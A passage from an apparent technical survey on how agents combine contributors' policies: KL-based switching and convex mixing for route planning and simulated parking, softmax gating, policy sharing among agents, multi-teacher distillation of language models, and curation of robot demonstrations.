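Suppose neither road in the example gives an immediate reward, but road B leads to a free parking space. The lowest possible cost of the rest of the trip is −2 from road B and 0 from road A. The adjusted rewards are then 2 and 0, so the costs are the same as in the last column of the table, and the car follows contributor 2. The agent can therefore choose a contributor because of where its action leads, even if the agent would switch to another contributor at the next step.

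Working backwards also saves computation. With two contributors, six junctions and four steps, there are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign a contributor to each combination of junction and step. The algorithm finds the best one by calculating 48 costs.

### Why switching never costs more than one contributor

The recursion searches over all rules that choose a contributor based on the step and state. These include the rules that always choose the same contributor, so the best rule does at least as well as following any single contributor for the whole trip.

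The argument also works step by step. At the last step, the switch takes the lowest cost available, which cannot be higher than contributor $i$'s. Now suppose that from step $k+1$ onwards, the switch costs no more than contributor $i$ from any state. Then at step $k$, following contributor $i$ once and switching afterwards costs no more than following contributor $i$ to the end. The switch chooses an option that costs no more than this. Repeating this back to the first step covers the whole trip.

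Switching can greatly reduce the total cost when contributors are good at different parts of a task. Suppose that, whatever the state, contributor 1 has a cost of 0.1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, while contributor 2 has a cost of 0.9 and then 0.1. Following either one for both steps gives a total of 1.0, while switching from contributor 1 to contributor 2 gives 0.2. If contributor 1 had the lowest cost everywhere, the agent would always choose it, and the option to switch would not reduce the total.

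The guarantee covers the expected cost, measured by the agent's own target and reward, so a single trip can still go badly by chance. The agent will also drive into the post if every contributor does.

### Two small route-planning examples

Russo's own test used a map with six junctions and two contributors, which stand for other cars in the area. The agent, also a car, had to get from junction 1 to junction 6 within four steps, and its target behaviour favoured the route through junctions 2, 4 and 5. It drove 1–2–4–6 when the reward favoured junction 2 over junction 3, and 1–3–5–6 when the reward favoured junction 3.

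Each route is one random draw from the policies the algorithm selected. Russo does not report the cost of using either contributor alone, so the example illustrates how the choice responds to the reward but not how much switching reduces that cost.

Garrabé and Russo used a larger grid of 25 junctions. A car had eight steps to cross it and could choose among three navigation services. With no reward, the total cost was zero, so one of the services must have matched the target exactly at every junction the car could reach. In a second test, the reward penalised junction 18 and favoured junction 11. The car left its preferred route to avoid junction 18, at a cost of 1.57.

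They also compared the agent with an *oracle* that can use any policy, to find how much the agent loses by relying on contributors. They called the difference in cost the agent's *regret*. The oracle multiplies the target's probability for each next state by the exponential of the reward (adjusted for later steps), then rescales the results to sum to one.

In the example with two roads and a reward of 2, the oracle would take road B with probability 0.65, which gives a cost of −0.823. Switching between contributors gives a cost of −0.768, so the regret is only 0.055.

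Garrabé and Russo proved that the regret is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(L_k - l_k + 2R_k\right)$$

This treats each contributor as having its own target and reward. The numbers $l_k$ and $L_k$ are lower and upper limits on the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen contributor's target and the agent's, and $R_k$ is a limit on the difference between their rewards. The bound is zero when the contributors that the agent follows have the same targets and rewards as the agent, and it grows as these diverge.

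The bound can be far larger than the actual regret. If contributor 2 in the two-road example has no reward of their own, the bound is 6.77, more than 100 times the regret. In the 25-junction test with a reward, the bound was 27.32, which shows only that the oracle's cost was no lower than −25.75. Garrabé and Russo could have used their formula for the oracle to calculate the regret itself, but they report only the bound.

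### Parking cars on a university campus

The largest tests of switching involve simulated cars looking for parking. In *CRAWLING*, Garrabé and Russo (2022) built a navigation service around the algorithm and tested it on a model of the University of Salerno's campus. The state is the stretch of road a car is on, and each contributor supplies the probabilities of turning onto each possible next stretch. Every time the car enters a new stretch, the service updates the rewards, plans several stretches ahead, chooses a contributor and draws the next turn from that contributor's probabilities.

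In the main test, 150 cars arrived at 15-second intervals to fill three car parks with 50 spaces each. Roadworks on the northern ramp slowed traffic there to less than 1 km/h. The reward was 100 for a road beside a car park with free spaces, −10 for a road beside a full one, and −20 for a road with very slow traffic. The table shows the averages for different numbers of cars using the service.

| Cars using the service | Time on obstructed roads | Time to park |
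|---|---|---|
| 0 | 754 seconds | 2,143 seconds |
| 50 | 613 seconds | 1,999 seconds |
| 100 | 280 seconds | 1,465 seconds |
| 150 | 4 seconds | 1,186 seconds |

The average time to park fell by 45%, from about 36 minutes to 20, when every car used the service, but by only 7% when a third of the cars used it. The study's p-values compare earlier and later runs of the same setting, so they do not test whether the service made a difference.

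The comparison gives little evidence about the effect of switching between contributors. Cars without the service set off on the shortest route to their car park, and those coming from the north all went to the same one, via the ramp with the roadworks. Cars with the service knew about the roadworks and could go to a different car park. An ordinary route planner with the same information might have done just as well. Garrabé and Russo tested neither such a planner nor a car that followed a single contributor throughout.

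The crowd was also artificial. The researchers used routing software to create six contributors, each directing cars to a different place on or near the campus. They made a seventh by merging the routes to two of the car parks, to imitate records left by earlier drivers. All seven were competent, and none was designed to mislead.

Garrabé and Russo's 2023 version of *CRAWLING* adds a test in the centre of Salerno with 300 cars, 22 car parks and a contributor for each car park. Without the service, the fleet did not finish parking in the time allowed, but it parked significantly faster when every car had the service. The cars without the service again had obstructions on their preferred routes, so this test has the same weakness.

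### What the agent needs in advance

The method doesn't require an estimate of each contributor's skill, but someone has to specify the target behaviour and the reward, including how large the reward is compared with the KL divergence. In the parking study, each contributor gave a high probability to the recommended road and a small one to each of the others. If these probabilities were 0.94 and 0.01, with six other roads, the divergence between two contributors who recommend different roads would be about 4.2. A reward of 100 for a free space easily outweighs that, so the passengers' preferred route would matter mainly when no car park was within the planning range.

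When CRAWLING runs without a target, it treats every next road as equally desirable, which favours unpredictable contributors. In the two-road example, contributor 1 would receive a penalty of 0.368, contributor 2 would receive 0.193, and someone who chose at random would receive zero.

A target that rules out a road causes a different problem, because any contributor who might take that road has an infinite divergence from the target, whatever the reward at the end of it. Russo checks for such contributors and leaves them out, which he considers harmless in practice. But this could exclude the only contributor who knows a useful detour, so the target should give at least a small probability to every road the agent might need.

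The agent also needs each contributor's full distribution over next states, in every state it might reach. Navigation software can provide this, but a person who has recorded 50 demonstrations cannot. The agent would have to estimate the probabilities from the recordings, and switching between contributors can take it to states the recordings don't cover. Estimation errors also bias the choice, because the contributor who looks best is often one the agent has overrated. The guarantee then applies to the estimated policies and may not hold for the real ones.

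Even a perfect estimate may be unusable if the contributor and agent have different bodies. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) separates the choice of an action from the way the system responds to it. Combining the two gives the probability of each next state:

$$\pi^{(i)}(x_k \mid x_{k-1}) = \sum_u f(x_k \mid x_{k-1}, u)\, g^{(i)}(u \mid x_{k-1})$$

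Here $g^{(i)}$ is the contributor's rule for choosing an action $u$, and $f$ describes what the action does. Two similar cars can take the same turn, so a policy for one works for the other. A robot with a weaker arm may be unable to reach the states that a stronger robot's policy requires.

The algorithm has to calculate a cost for each state, which limits how many states there can be. The mathematics also covers continuous states, but a computer still has to represent the adjusted reward across all of them. A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states, not counting the objects around it. In CRAWLING, the computing time grew in proportion to the number of contributors but roughly exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead, because each extra step brought more roads within reach. With up to six contributors and five steps on the campus map, the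 calculation still took less time than a car typically needs to drive along one stretch of road.

Finally, the information has to be true, especially reports about the world, because false ones change the reward by which the agent judges every contributor. It does not matter much whether a contributor really drives the way their policy describes, because the agent evaluates and then follows the policy it receives. Russo even allows contributors to add noise to their policies for privacy.

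In a test in the 2023 version of CRAWLING, the first of 20 cars met a blocked ramp and the service posted a warning on Twitter. The service then gave the ramp a reward of −100, and the cars behind took another route. The software recognised warnings by looking for a particular hashtag, the word "blocked" and the name of a road, and it ignored old messages. It did not check whether the road was blocked, so a single false warning could also have diverted the other cars. Garrabé and Russo leave the question of how far to trust such messages to future work.

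## Mixing contributors' policies, and learning from other machines

An agent that switches between contributors' policies can miss a mixture that suits its task better than any single policy. Garrabé and colleagues proved that, contrary to what Russo had stated, choosing the mixture's weights at each step is a convex problem. This let them find the best mixture reliably by computer, because in a convex problem a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

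Mixing policies means averaging the contributors' action probabilities and then sampling one action, which avoids the crash caused by averaging the actions themselves. Because the mixing weights depend on the state, the agent can then stay on the side of the post it has taken.

### Why the exact problem is convex

At each step, the agent chooses the weights $\alpha$ that minimise

$$J(\alpha) = D_{KL}\Big(\sum_i \alpha^{(i)}\pi^{(i)} \,\Big\|\, p\Big) - \sum_i \alpha^{(i)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)}}\left[\bar r\right]$$

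The KL divergence is convex in its first argument, which here is the mixture. The mixture is linear in the weights, so the divergence is also convex in the weights. The expected reward is linear in the weights, so subtracting it preserves convexity. Russo's inequality, by which a mixture's divergence is never more than the weighted average of the contributors' divergences, is the definition of this convexity.

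With two contributors and a weight $w$ on the second, the curvature is easy to calculate:

$$\frac{d^2J}{dw^2} = \sum_x \frac{\left(\pi^{(2)}(x)-\pi^{(1)}(x)\right)^2}{\pi_w(x)}$$

where $\pi_w$ is the mixture. Every term is a square divided by a probability, so the sum can't be negative. Garrabé and colleagues did the equivalent calculation for any number of contributors. They assumed that the contributors' probabilities stay between fixed positive limits, which keeps the derivatives finite.

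The proof covers the weights at one step, with the weights for later steps already fixed. The cost of a whole trip need not be convex in all the weights together, because earlier weights affect the chance of reaching a junction, and that chance multiplies the cost of what happens there. Working backwards from the last step avoids this problem.

In the earlier two-road example, the target takes road B with probability 0.2, while contributors 1 and 2 take it with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8. The table compares the best switch with the best mixture for different rewards on road B.

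| Reward for road B | Cost of the best switch | Best weight on contributor 2 | Cost of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.14 | −0.080 | 0.48 | −0.354 |
| 2 | −0.768 | 0.78 | −0.823 |
| 3 | −1.568 | 1 | −1.568 |

With a reward of 2, the mixture matches the oracle, so the agent loses nothing by relying on contributors. Mixing helps most at a reward of about 1.14, where the two contributors are almost equally good. Above about 2.77, mixing doesn't help, because the ideal policy would take road B more often than either contributor does, and the best the agent can do is follow contributor 2.

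### Limiting unsafe moves

The 2023 method also lets the agent limit how often it enters places it should avoid. At each step, the probability that the next state lies in an allowed set $\mathcal{X}_k$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(X_k \in \mathcal{X}_k \mid x_{k-1}) \ge 1 - \epsilon_k$$

Under a mixture, this probability is the weighted average of the contributors' own probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A solution therefore exists only if at least one contributor satisfies the constraint alone.

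Suppose the car may take road B at most half the time, and the reward is still 2. Contributor 2 breaks this limit, so a switch would have to use contributor 1, with a cost of −0.163. A mixture with a weight of 0.57 on contributor 2 takes road B exactly half the time and has a cost of −0.777, which is lower than that of even the best switch without the limit. If the limit were 5%, there would be no solution, because even contributor 1 takes road B 10% of the time.

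The constraint allows a small risk at every step, so the overall risk grows with the number of steps. With a limit of 2.7%, which Garrabé and colleagues used in two of their tests, an agent that faced the full risk at ten steps would have a 24% chance of making at least one forbidden move.

### Parking with mixed policies

Garrabé and colleagues used the simulated Salerno campus again to compare mixing with switching. In each run, 100 cars arrived five seconds apart and looked for spaces in two car parks with room for 50 cars each. An obstruction slowed traffic on the main road into the campus to less than 1 km/h. The reward was 3.8 beside a car park with free spaces and −20 on an obstructed road.

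Garrabé and colleagues ran ten simulations of each method. The average time to park (presumably in seconds) was 151 with mixing and 225 with switching, with standard deviations of 31 and 20. The difference is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Switching also left some cars without a space at the end. They do not explain how the average treats those cars, and leaving them out would make switching look better than it was.

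This is stronger evidence than the earlier campus tests because it compares two ways of using contributors, rather than informed cars with uninformed ones. But the theory guarantees only a lower cost, not faster parking. One possible explanation for the faster parking is that switching sends all the cars in the same position to the same contributor, while mixing spreads them over several routes. The size of the reward may also matter. The earlier tests used a reward of 100 for a free space, and in the two-road example a reward that large would remove any advantage of mixing.

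The researchers also tried the method in a real car. A phone tracked the car's position, and an onboard computer placed a copy of the car in the simulated traffic and gave the driver spoken directions. The car's target behaviour led to one car park, but a constraint ruled out the road to it, so the algorithm directed the driver to the other one. Calculating each set of directions took about half a second on average in the experiments, and about one second in the slowest setting of a separate test with up to six contributors and five steps. The road test shows that the method is fast enough to use in a real car, but because it involved only one car, it doesn't show whether the method saves time on the road.

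### Mixing rules for action

So far the agent has mixed probabilities of next states, which assumes it can bring those states about. Rossi, Garrabé and Russo (2024), in *Free-Gate*, drop this assumption. Their contributors are simple rules for choosing actions, called primitives, and a separate model predicts what each action does. The agent minimises the KL divergence between its behaviour and a target for both actions and states, plus the expected cost of its actions and the resulting states. The problem is still convex at each step, however complicated the environment, because the probability of each action and its outcome is linear in the primitives' weights.

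They also proved that the mixture has a strictly lower cost than any primitive alone if no primitive is a linear combination of the others and the best weights use at least two of them.

Their test used a small wheeled robot in a 3.2 by 2 metre area with three obstacles. The robot had four primitives, one each for moving left, right, up and down. None could complete the task alone, but the mixture reached the goal without hitting an obstacle in all five simulated runs, and a real robot also succeeded. The robot stayed at the goal although it had no primitive for stopping. It moved at most about 7 mm along each axis per time step, so moves in opposite directions could largely cancel out.

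Some of the robot's knowledge, however, came from a built-in controller rather than the primitives. This controller already steered towards the goal but ignored obstacles, and it set the target for the robot's actions. The researchers also replaced the full backward calculation with a rough estimate of later costs. They did not compare the method with switching or any other planner.

### Softmax weights from an entropy term

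In many AI systems, a *softmax* function sets the weights on different experts. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, with higher scores receiving more weight. Designers usually choose this function themselves. Rossi, Centorrino and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization*, derive it from the agent's task with a model called GateMod. The agent minimises

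$$F(w) - \varepsilon H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

Here $F$ is the KL divergence from the target, which can include rewards and costs. The entropy $H$ is highest when all the weights are equal, so a larger $\varepsilon$ favours spreading weight across the contributors. The best weights satisfy

$$w^* = \mathrm{softmax}\left(-\nabla F(w^*)/\varepsilon\right)$$

A primitive gets less weight if giving it more would raise the divergence faster. The best weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the agent has to solve for them. GateMod starts from a guess and moves it continuously towards the softmax of the current scores:

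$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = -w + \mathrm{softmax}\left(-\nabla F(w)/\varepsilon\right)$$

Rossi and colleagues proved that the distance to the solution shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/\tau}$ from any valid starting point. They also designed a neural circuit that could carry out the calculation.

In the two-road example with a reward of 2, the best weight on contributor 2 is 0.78 without the entropy term. It falls to 0.74 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.59 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.51 for $\varepsilon = 10$. Excluding the entropy term, the mixture for $\varepsilon = 10$ has a cost of −0.749, which is worse than switching to contributor 2. The entropy term makes the weights smoother and easier to calculate, but a large one can more than cancel the benefit of mixing.

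Rossi and colleagues first tested GateMod on a simulated flock of 40 birds. Each bird mixed three primitives: keep away from close neighbours, match the neighbours' direction, and move towards the group. The birds started at random positions and came to fly in the same direction. When four of them also had a goal, the whole flock reached it without splitting up.

In the flock without leaders, the weights became almost equal once the birds were aligned. Rossi and colleagues suggest that this reveals a hidden principle of balance between the three forces. But the entropy term pushes the weights towards equality, so some of the balance may come from the method.

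Their other test used people's choices in a *bandit* task, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. The 44 people in one experiment and 45 in the other each made 200 choices between two options. GateMod mixed three simple rules: pick the option with the highest expected reward, pick the most uncertain one, or pick the least uncertain one. By a standard statistical comparison, it explained people's choices better than an earlier model that combined two more complex strategies.

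The comparison is not fully independent, because GateMod used the earlier model as its target. In the second experiment, the weights also showed regular bursts of interest in uncertain options, which Rossi and colleagues interpret as people alternating between exploring and using what they had learned. However, the rewards changed every ten choices, which alone could make people explore at regular intervals.

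### Agents that reuse one another's policies

In the work so far, someone gives the agent a fixed set of policies. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, instead let a group of agents find useful policies among themselves while they are all still learning. Each agent has its own task. Their method, MOSAIC, has four steps:

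1. An agent summarises its task from 128 recent combinations of state, action and reward, and sends the summary to the other agents.
2. Each of the others replies with its own summary and its latest reward.
3. The agent requests policies only from those with a similar task (a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1) and a higher reward than its own.
4. It combines these policies with its own and continues training.

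All the agents share one neural network whose connections never change. A policy is a *mask*, a list of scores that determines which connections are active. To combine policies, the agent takes a weighted average of the masks and activates the connections whose average is positive. If an agent has a reward of $r$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and receives $K$ masks, the starting weights are

$$\beta_{\text{own}} = 0.5 + 0.5r, \qquad \beta_{\text{other}} = \frac{0.5(1-r)}{K}$$

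An agent with a reward of 0.2 that receives four masks gives its own mask a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. An agent with the highest possible reward gives the others no weight. Training then adjusts the weights and the agent's own mask. The convexity result does not apply here because this method averages the networks' internal values instead of their action probabilities. The combined policy can therefore be worse than any of the policies it combines until training corrects this.

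The table gives the total reward across all tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Tasks | With sharing | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 navigation tasks with images | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| 14 tasks of crossing connected rooms | 9.04 | 3.96 |
| 14 tasks of crossing a grid with obstacles | 11.67 | 10.78 |

Agents working alone failed 18 of the 28 image tasks on average, while agents that shared policies failed only two. The tasks came in seven levels of difficulty, and a random agent would almost never reach the reward on the hardest. Agents on easy tasks succeeded first, and their policies then gave the others a useful starting point. On the grid tasks, where agents already did well alone, sharing mainly sped up training. The group reached 75% of the maximum reward after 119 rounds instead of 291.

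Choosing whom to learn from also mattered. When agents ignored task similarity, the total on the image tasks fell from 26.0 to 20.1. When they ignored other agents' rewards, the final total was almost the same, at 25.6, but they took about twice as long to reach half the maximum. With starting weights fixed at 0.5 each for the agent's own policy and the rest, performance dropped sharply each time new masks arrived.

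Nath and colleagues note some limits. Agents compare raw rewards, so an agent whose task gives higher rewards could look more skilled than it is. All agents need the same underlying network, and a flawed policy could spread quickly through the group.

### Learning from agents that share nothing

In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) study bandit tasks in which a learner can watch other agents but has no access to their policies or rewards. The others may be experts, beginners or agents with different goals, and the learner does not know which.

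From its own rewards, the learner calculates $\pi_{TS}(a)$, the probability that each option $a$ is the best one. It also estimates each observed agent's policy $\hat\pi_i$ from recent choices, then combines the two by multiplication:

$$\tilde\pi_i(a) = \frac{\pi_{TS}(a)\,\hat\pi_i(a)^{1/c}}{Z_i}, \qquad F_i = -c\log Z_i$$

The number $Z_i$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $c$ controls how much the learner's own experience counts. The *free energy* $F_i$ is lower when the observed agent consistently chooses options that the learner also rates highly. The learner follows the combined policy with the lowest free energy, unless its own policy has a lower one.

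Suppose there are three options and $c = 0.5$:

| Policy | Probabilities of options 1, 2 and 3 | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's own | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Agent A | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Agent B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.00 |

The learner combines its policy with agent A's and chooses option 2 about 96% of the time. If option 2 gives low rewards, the learner lowers its estimate of that option, agent A's free energy rises, and the learner stops following A. The learner thus uses its own rewards to check the other agents' policies. Mirzaei and colleagues proved that the method eventually reaches the best policy if $c$ is between 0 and 1.

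Most of the simulations had ten options, and the best one gave a reward 90% of the time. When the only other agent chose at random or always picked the worst option, the learner did about as well as it would have alone. It did better than it would have alone when it watched another learner, even one with a weaker method, because the weaker method sometimes found the best option first. In another test, three observed agents each had a different set of three options, and only one set included the learner's best option. The learner came to favour the agent with that set and benefited within the first 200 choices.

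This caution was a disadvantage when an agent that always chose the best option was present. An earlier method that relies on other agents more readily did better in that case, although adjusting the new method's settings could close the gap. But the earlier method did very badly when no competent agent was present. Bandit tasks are much simpler than steering a robot, because a choice never changes the situation the agent faces next.

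### One language model from several specialists

Language model developers have a similar problem. Reinforcement learning can turn copies of a model into specialists in mathematics, coding or following instructions, but users want all of these skills in one model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, in which the specialists all teach one student model.

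For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The student writes an answer, and a specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each token $y$ after the preceding text $x$. The feedback is

$$A = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the feedback is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are the other way round, the feedback is −0.69.

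This is close to DAgger, except that a teacher model is always available. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites compounding error as the reason not to train the student only on its teachers' answers.

The general rule in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is to minimise a weighted sum of divergences from the teachers:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\right)$$

If two teachers graded the same text, this would multiply their policies instead of adding them. If the teachers have equal weight and take road B with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, the best student takes it with probability 0.40, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary mixture. The difference is larger when one teacher rules an option out, because the student must rule it out too. Laboratories mostly avoid such conflicts by having each specialist teach only its own subject. *Motif 3* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super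 and Lightning* (2026) describe two other versions.

| Model | Specialists | How their feedback is combined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Weighted sum, comparing probabilities for every possible token |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | One specialist per example, comparing probabilities for every possible token |
| Motif 3 | Seven | One specialist per example, using only the tokens the student wrote |
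| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Four | One specialist per subject, plus a 10% share for the student as its own anchor |

An anchor is meant to stop the student from drifting. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a later model, MiMo-V2.5, whose anchor is a frozen copy of the student. MiMo-V2.5 is also rewarded for the outcome of its answers, so its abilities are not limited by those of its teachers.

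The method can preserve most of the specialists' skill. In *MOPD* (2026), the student version of MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. But a more capable teacher is not always better. When the researchers replaced a smaller model's mathematics teacher with a stronger model that wrote differently, scores on two benchmarks fell from 51.5 and 65.3 to 45.6 and 51.6. With another version of the training objective, both scores fell below 1. A possible explanation, from *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), is that the student can make less use of the feedback when it and the teacher favour different next tokens.

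For this reason, the specialists usually start from the same model as the student. They are much more alike than the people in a crowd and may share some errors.

Specialists can interfere with one another even when each has its own subject, because all their feedback changes the same student. In one test in *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), a student's score on medical questions fell from 44.1 to 5.2 while its score on legal questions rose from 44.7 to 68.1. Its average over four benchmarks still rose slightly, so the average alone would not have revealed the drop. Three modified versions of the method scored between 48.9 and 55.2 on the medical questions.

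*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) traces a similar problem to the strength of the feedback. At three model sizes, a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the student's training. Rescaling each subject's feedback by how much it varied improved the results, mainly by weakening the feedback on instructions. Fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well.

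## Whether more demonstrations make up for weaker ones

Switching, mixing and distillation all start from finished policies. Most crowds supply recorded demonstrations instead, and whoever trains the agent has to decide whether to use all of them or remove the weaker ones. Estimates of each contributor's skill can show which demonstrations are weaker, but not whether removing them would improve the agent.

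The answer depends partly on how much data there is, because extra recordings reduce random error but not a shared bias. Suppose the best steering value in some situation is −0.7. Good drivers average −0.7, weak drivers average −0.5, and both groups vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. If 30% of the $n$ recordings come from weak drivers, the expected squared error of the overall average is

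$$0.06^2 + \frac{0.09}{n}$$

If only the good drivers' recordings remain, it is $0.09/(0.7n)$. With 10 recordings, pooling is slightly better (0.0126 versus 0.0129), but with 100, removing the weak drivers is much better (0.0013 versus 0.0045). A real policy also applies what it learns in one situation to others, so nobody can calculate the crossover point in advance. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the data and keep the learning method the same.

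### One expert or six mixed operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, ran an early test of this kind. They used RoboTurk to record two datasets for each of several simulated tasks. One contained 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator. The other contained 300 demonstrations by six people, 50 from each: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. (ILEED's test with the square nut later used the same six people's recordings.)

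The table compares plain cloning with cloning by a recurrent network. In the transport task, two robot arms must take a hammer out of a closed container, pass it from one arm to the other and put it in a bin.

| Task | Plain, one expert | Plain, six people | Recurrent, one expert | Recurrent, six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
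| Transport | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |
| Transport, using camera images | 55.3% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 42.0% |

The six people's dataset was 50% larger than the other one, but it never gave a better result. The figures average the best checkpoint from each of three training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic for both datasets.

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained the recurrent network on parts of the expert's data, so we can estimate how many expert demonstrations would match the six people's 300. On the nut task, 100 expert demonstrations gave 67.3% success and 200 gave 84.0%. Linear interpolation between those results gives a match at about 164. On the transport task with camera images, 40 expert demonstrations gave 30.7% and 100 gave 60.1%, which gives a match at only about 63. More data can therefore make up for weaker data, but it took about two of the six people's demonstrations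 to replace one of the expert's on the nut task and nearly five on the transport task.

Whether weaker data helps at all can depend on the learning method. The next table shows the effect on the nut task of adding the two inexperienced operators' 100 demonstrations to the two experienced operators' 100.

| Method | Experienced only | Experienced and inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 58.7% | 46.7% |
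| Recurrent network | 66.0% | 73.3% |
| Plain cloning, camera images | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| Recurrent network, camera images | 60.0% | 57.3% |

The same recordings raised one method's success by 7 points and lowered another's by 12. This may be because a network with a memory can infer from the steps so far which operator's style it is following, and continue in that style. Being able to represent several ways of doing the task also mattered more with the six people's data than with the expert's. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network's mixture output with a single predicted action, success on the nut task fell by 20 points with the six people's data and by 2 with the expert's.

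Researchers tested whether rewards could separate good recordings from bad ones. One operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, and the researchers marked which was which. Two standard methods for reinforcement learning from recorded data succeeded in 44.7% and 6.0% of attempts, while the recurrent clone, which ignored the marks, succeeded in 70.0%. The method that scored 44.7% had beaten cloning on machine-generated data, so success with artificial contributors may not carry over to people.

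### Removing what the robot cannot copy

In the next method, Demo-SCORE, the robot's own attempts provide the evidence. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start with demonstrations that all succeed. Some of them use methods that work for a person but that the robot can't copy reliably, such as picking up a marker pen by the edge of its cap. Demo-SCORE looks for these in five steps:

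1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several checkpoints of the policy, saved at different points in training, and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For each checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier that predicts from the robot's state whether the rollout will succeed. Keep the classifier that does best on the last checkpoint's rollouts.
4. Use this classifier to score the demonstrations, and remove those with low scores.
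5. Train the policy again on the rest.

If $q(s_t)$ is the predicted probability of success from state $s_t$, a demonstration of $T$ steps stays in the dataset if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(s_t) > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the classifier's average prediction over the rollouts used to train it. If that average is 0.6, a demonstration that averages 0.45 goes.

The main simulated test again used the square nut. Chen and colleagues mixed an expert's demonstrations with those of one or two scripted controllers that gripped the nut differently. The table shows averages over six such mixtures, with 256 test rollouts for each.

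| Method | 100 rollouts per checkpoint | 10 rollouts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Give less weight to demonstrations that the policy predicts badly | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Add all rollouts, labelled as successes or failures | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Add the robot's successful rollouts | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Demo-SCORE | 94.4% | 92.0% |

Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. Choosing the classifier without testing it on another checkpoint's rollouts lowered the average to 88.5%.

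Removing some demonstrations raised a real two-armed robot's success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, with 30 trials each. On one task, the method mostly removed demonstrations in which the robot approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side. A person checking the recordings might not have known that approaching from above was harder for the robot.

In a fifth task, the robot had to fill a cup with jelly beans and deliver it. The data were 124 recordings by visitors to the RoboCrowd café and 100 expert recordings. Removing demonstrations raised the rate of full success from 0% to 20%, and the average share of subtasks completed from 27% to 49%. But Chen and colleagues did not report results for a policy trained on the expert recordings alone. In RoboCrowd's own tests, such a policy did far better than one trained on all the recordings, so it's unclear whether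 the remaining café recordings helped.

### Scoring demonstrations by their influence

A classifier that looks only at states can blame the wrong demonstrations, because successful and failed rollouts often pass through similar states. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how each demonstration affected the actions that the robot took. They calculate the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ as

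$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout of $H$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the log-probability of the robot's action $a'$ would rise if training gave slightly more weight to the recorded action $a$. The estimate comes from the trained network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the policy for each demonstration.

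Suppose one rollout succeeds and one fails. Extra weight on demonstration A would raise the average support for the actions in the successful rollout by 0.3 and for those in the failed rollout by 0.1, so its influence is $(0.3 - 0.1)/2 = 0.1$. For demonstration B, the figures are 0.1 and 0.5, so its influence is −0.2 and it would be removed first.

Agia and colleagues tested this on the six people's recordings from 2021. A rival method, which scores how varied and predictable the demonstrations are, kept more of the skilled operators' recordings than CUPID did, but CUPID's policies performed as well or better. So the demonstrations people consider good are not always the most useful for training a policy.

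A test with a real robot shows how a quality score can filter out demonstrations of a method that doesn't work. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and one third picked it up. The researchers then redistributed the weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Scores based on consistency were higher for the smoother sliding demonstrations, and the resulting policies still failed. However, CUPID had an advantage because it used 25 rollouts with the altered bin, without which it could not have detected that sliding would fail.

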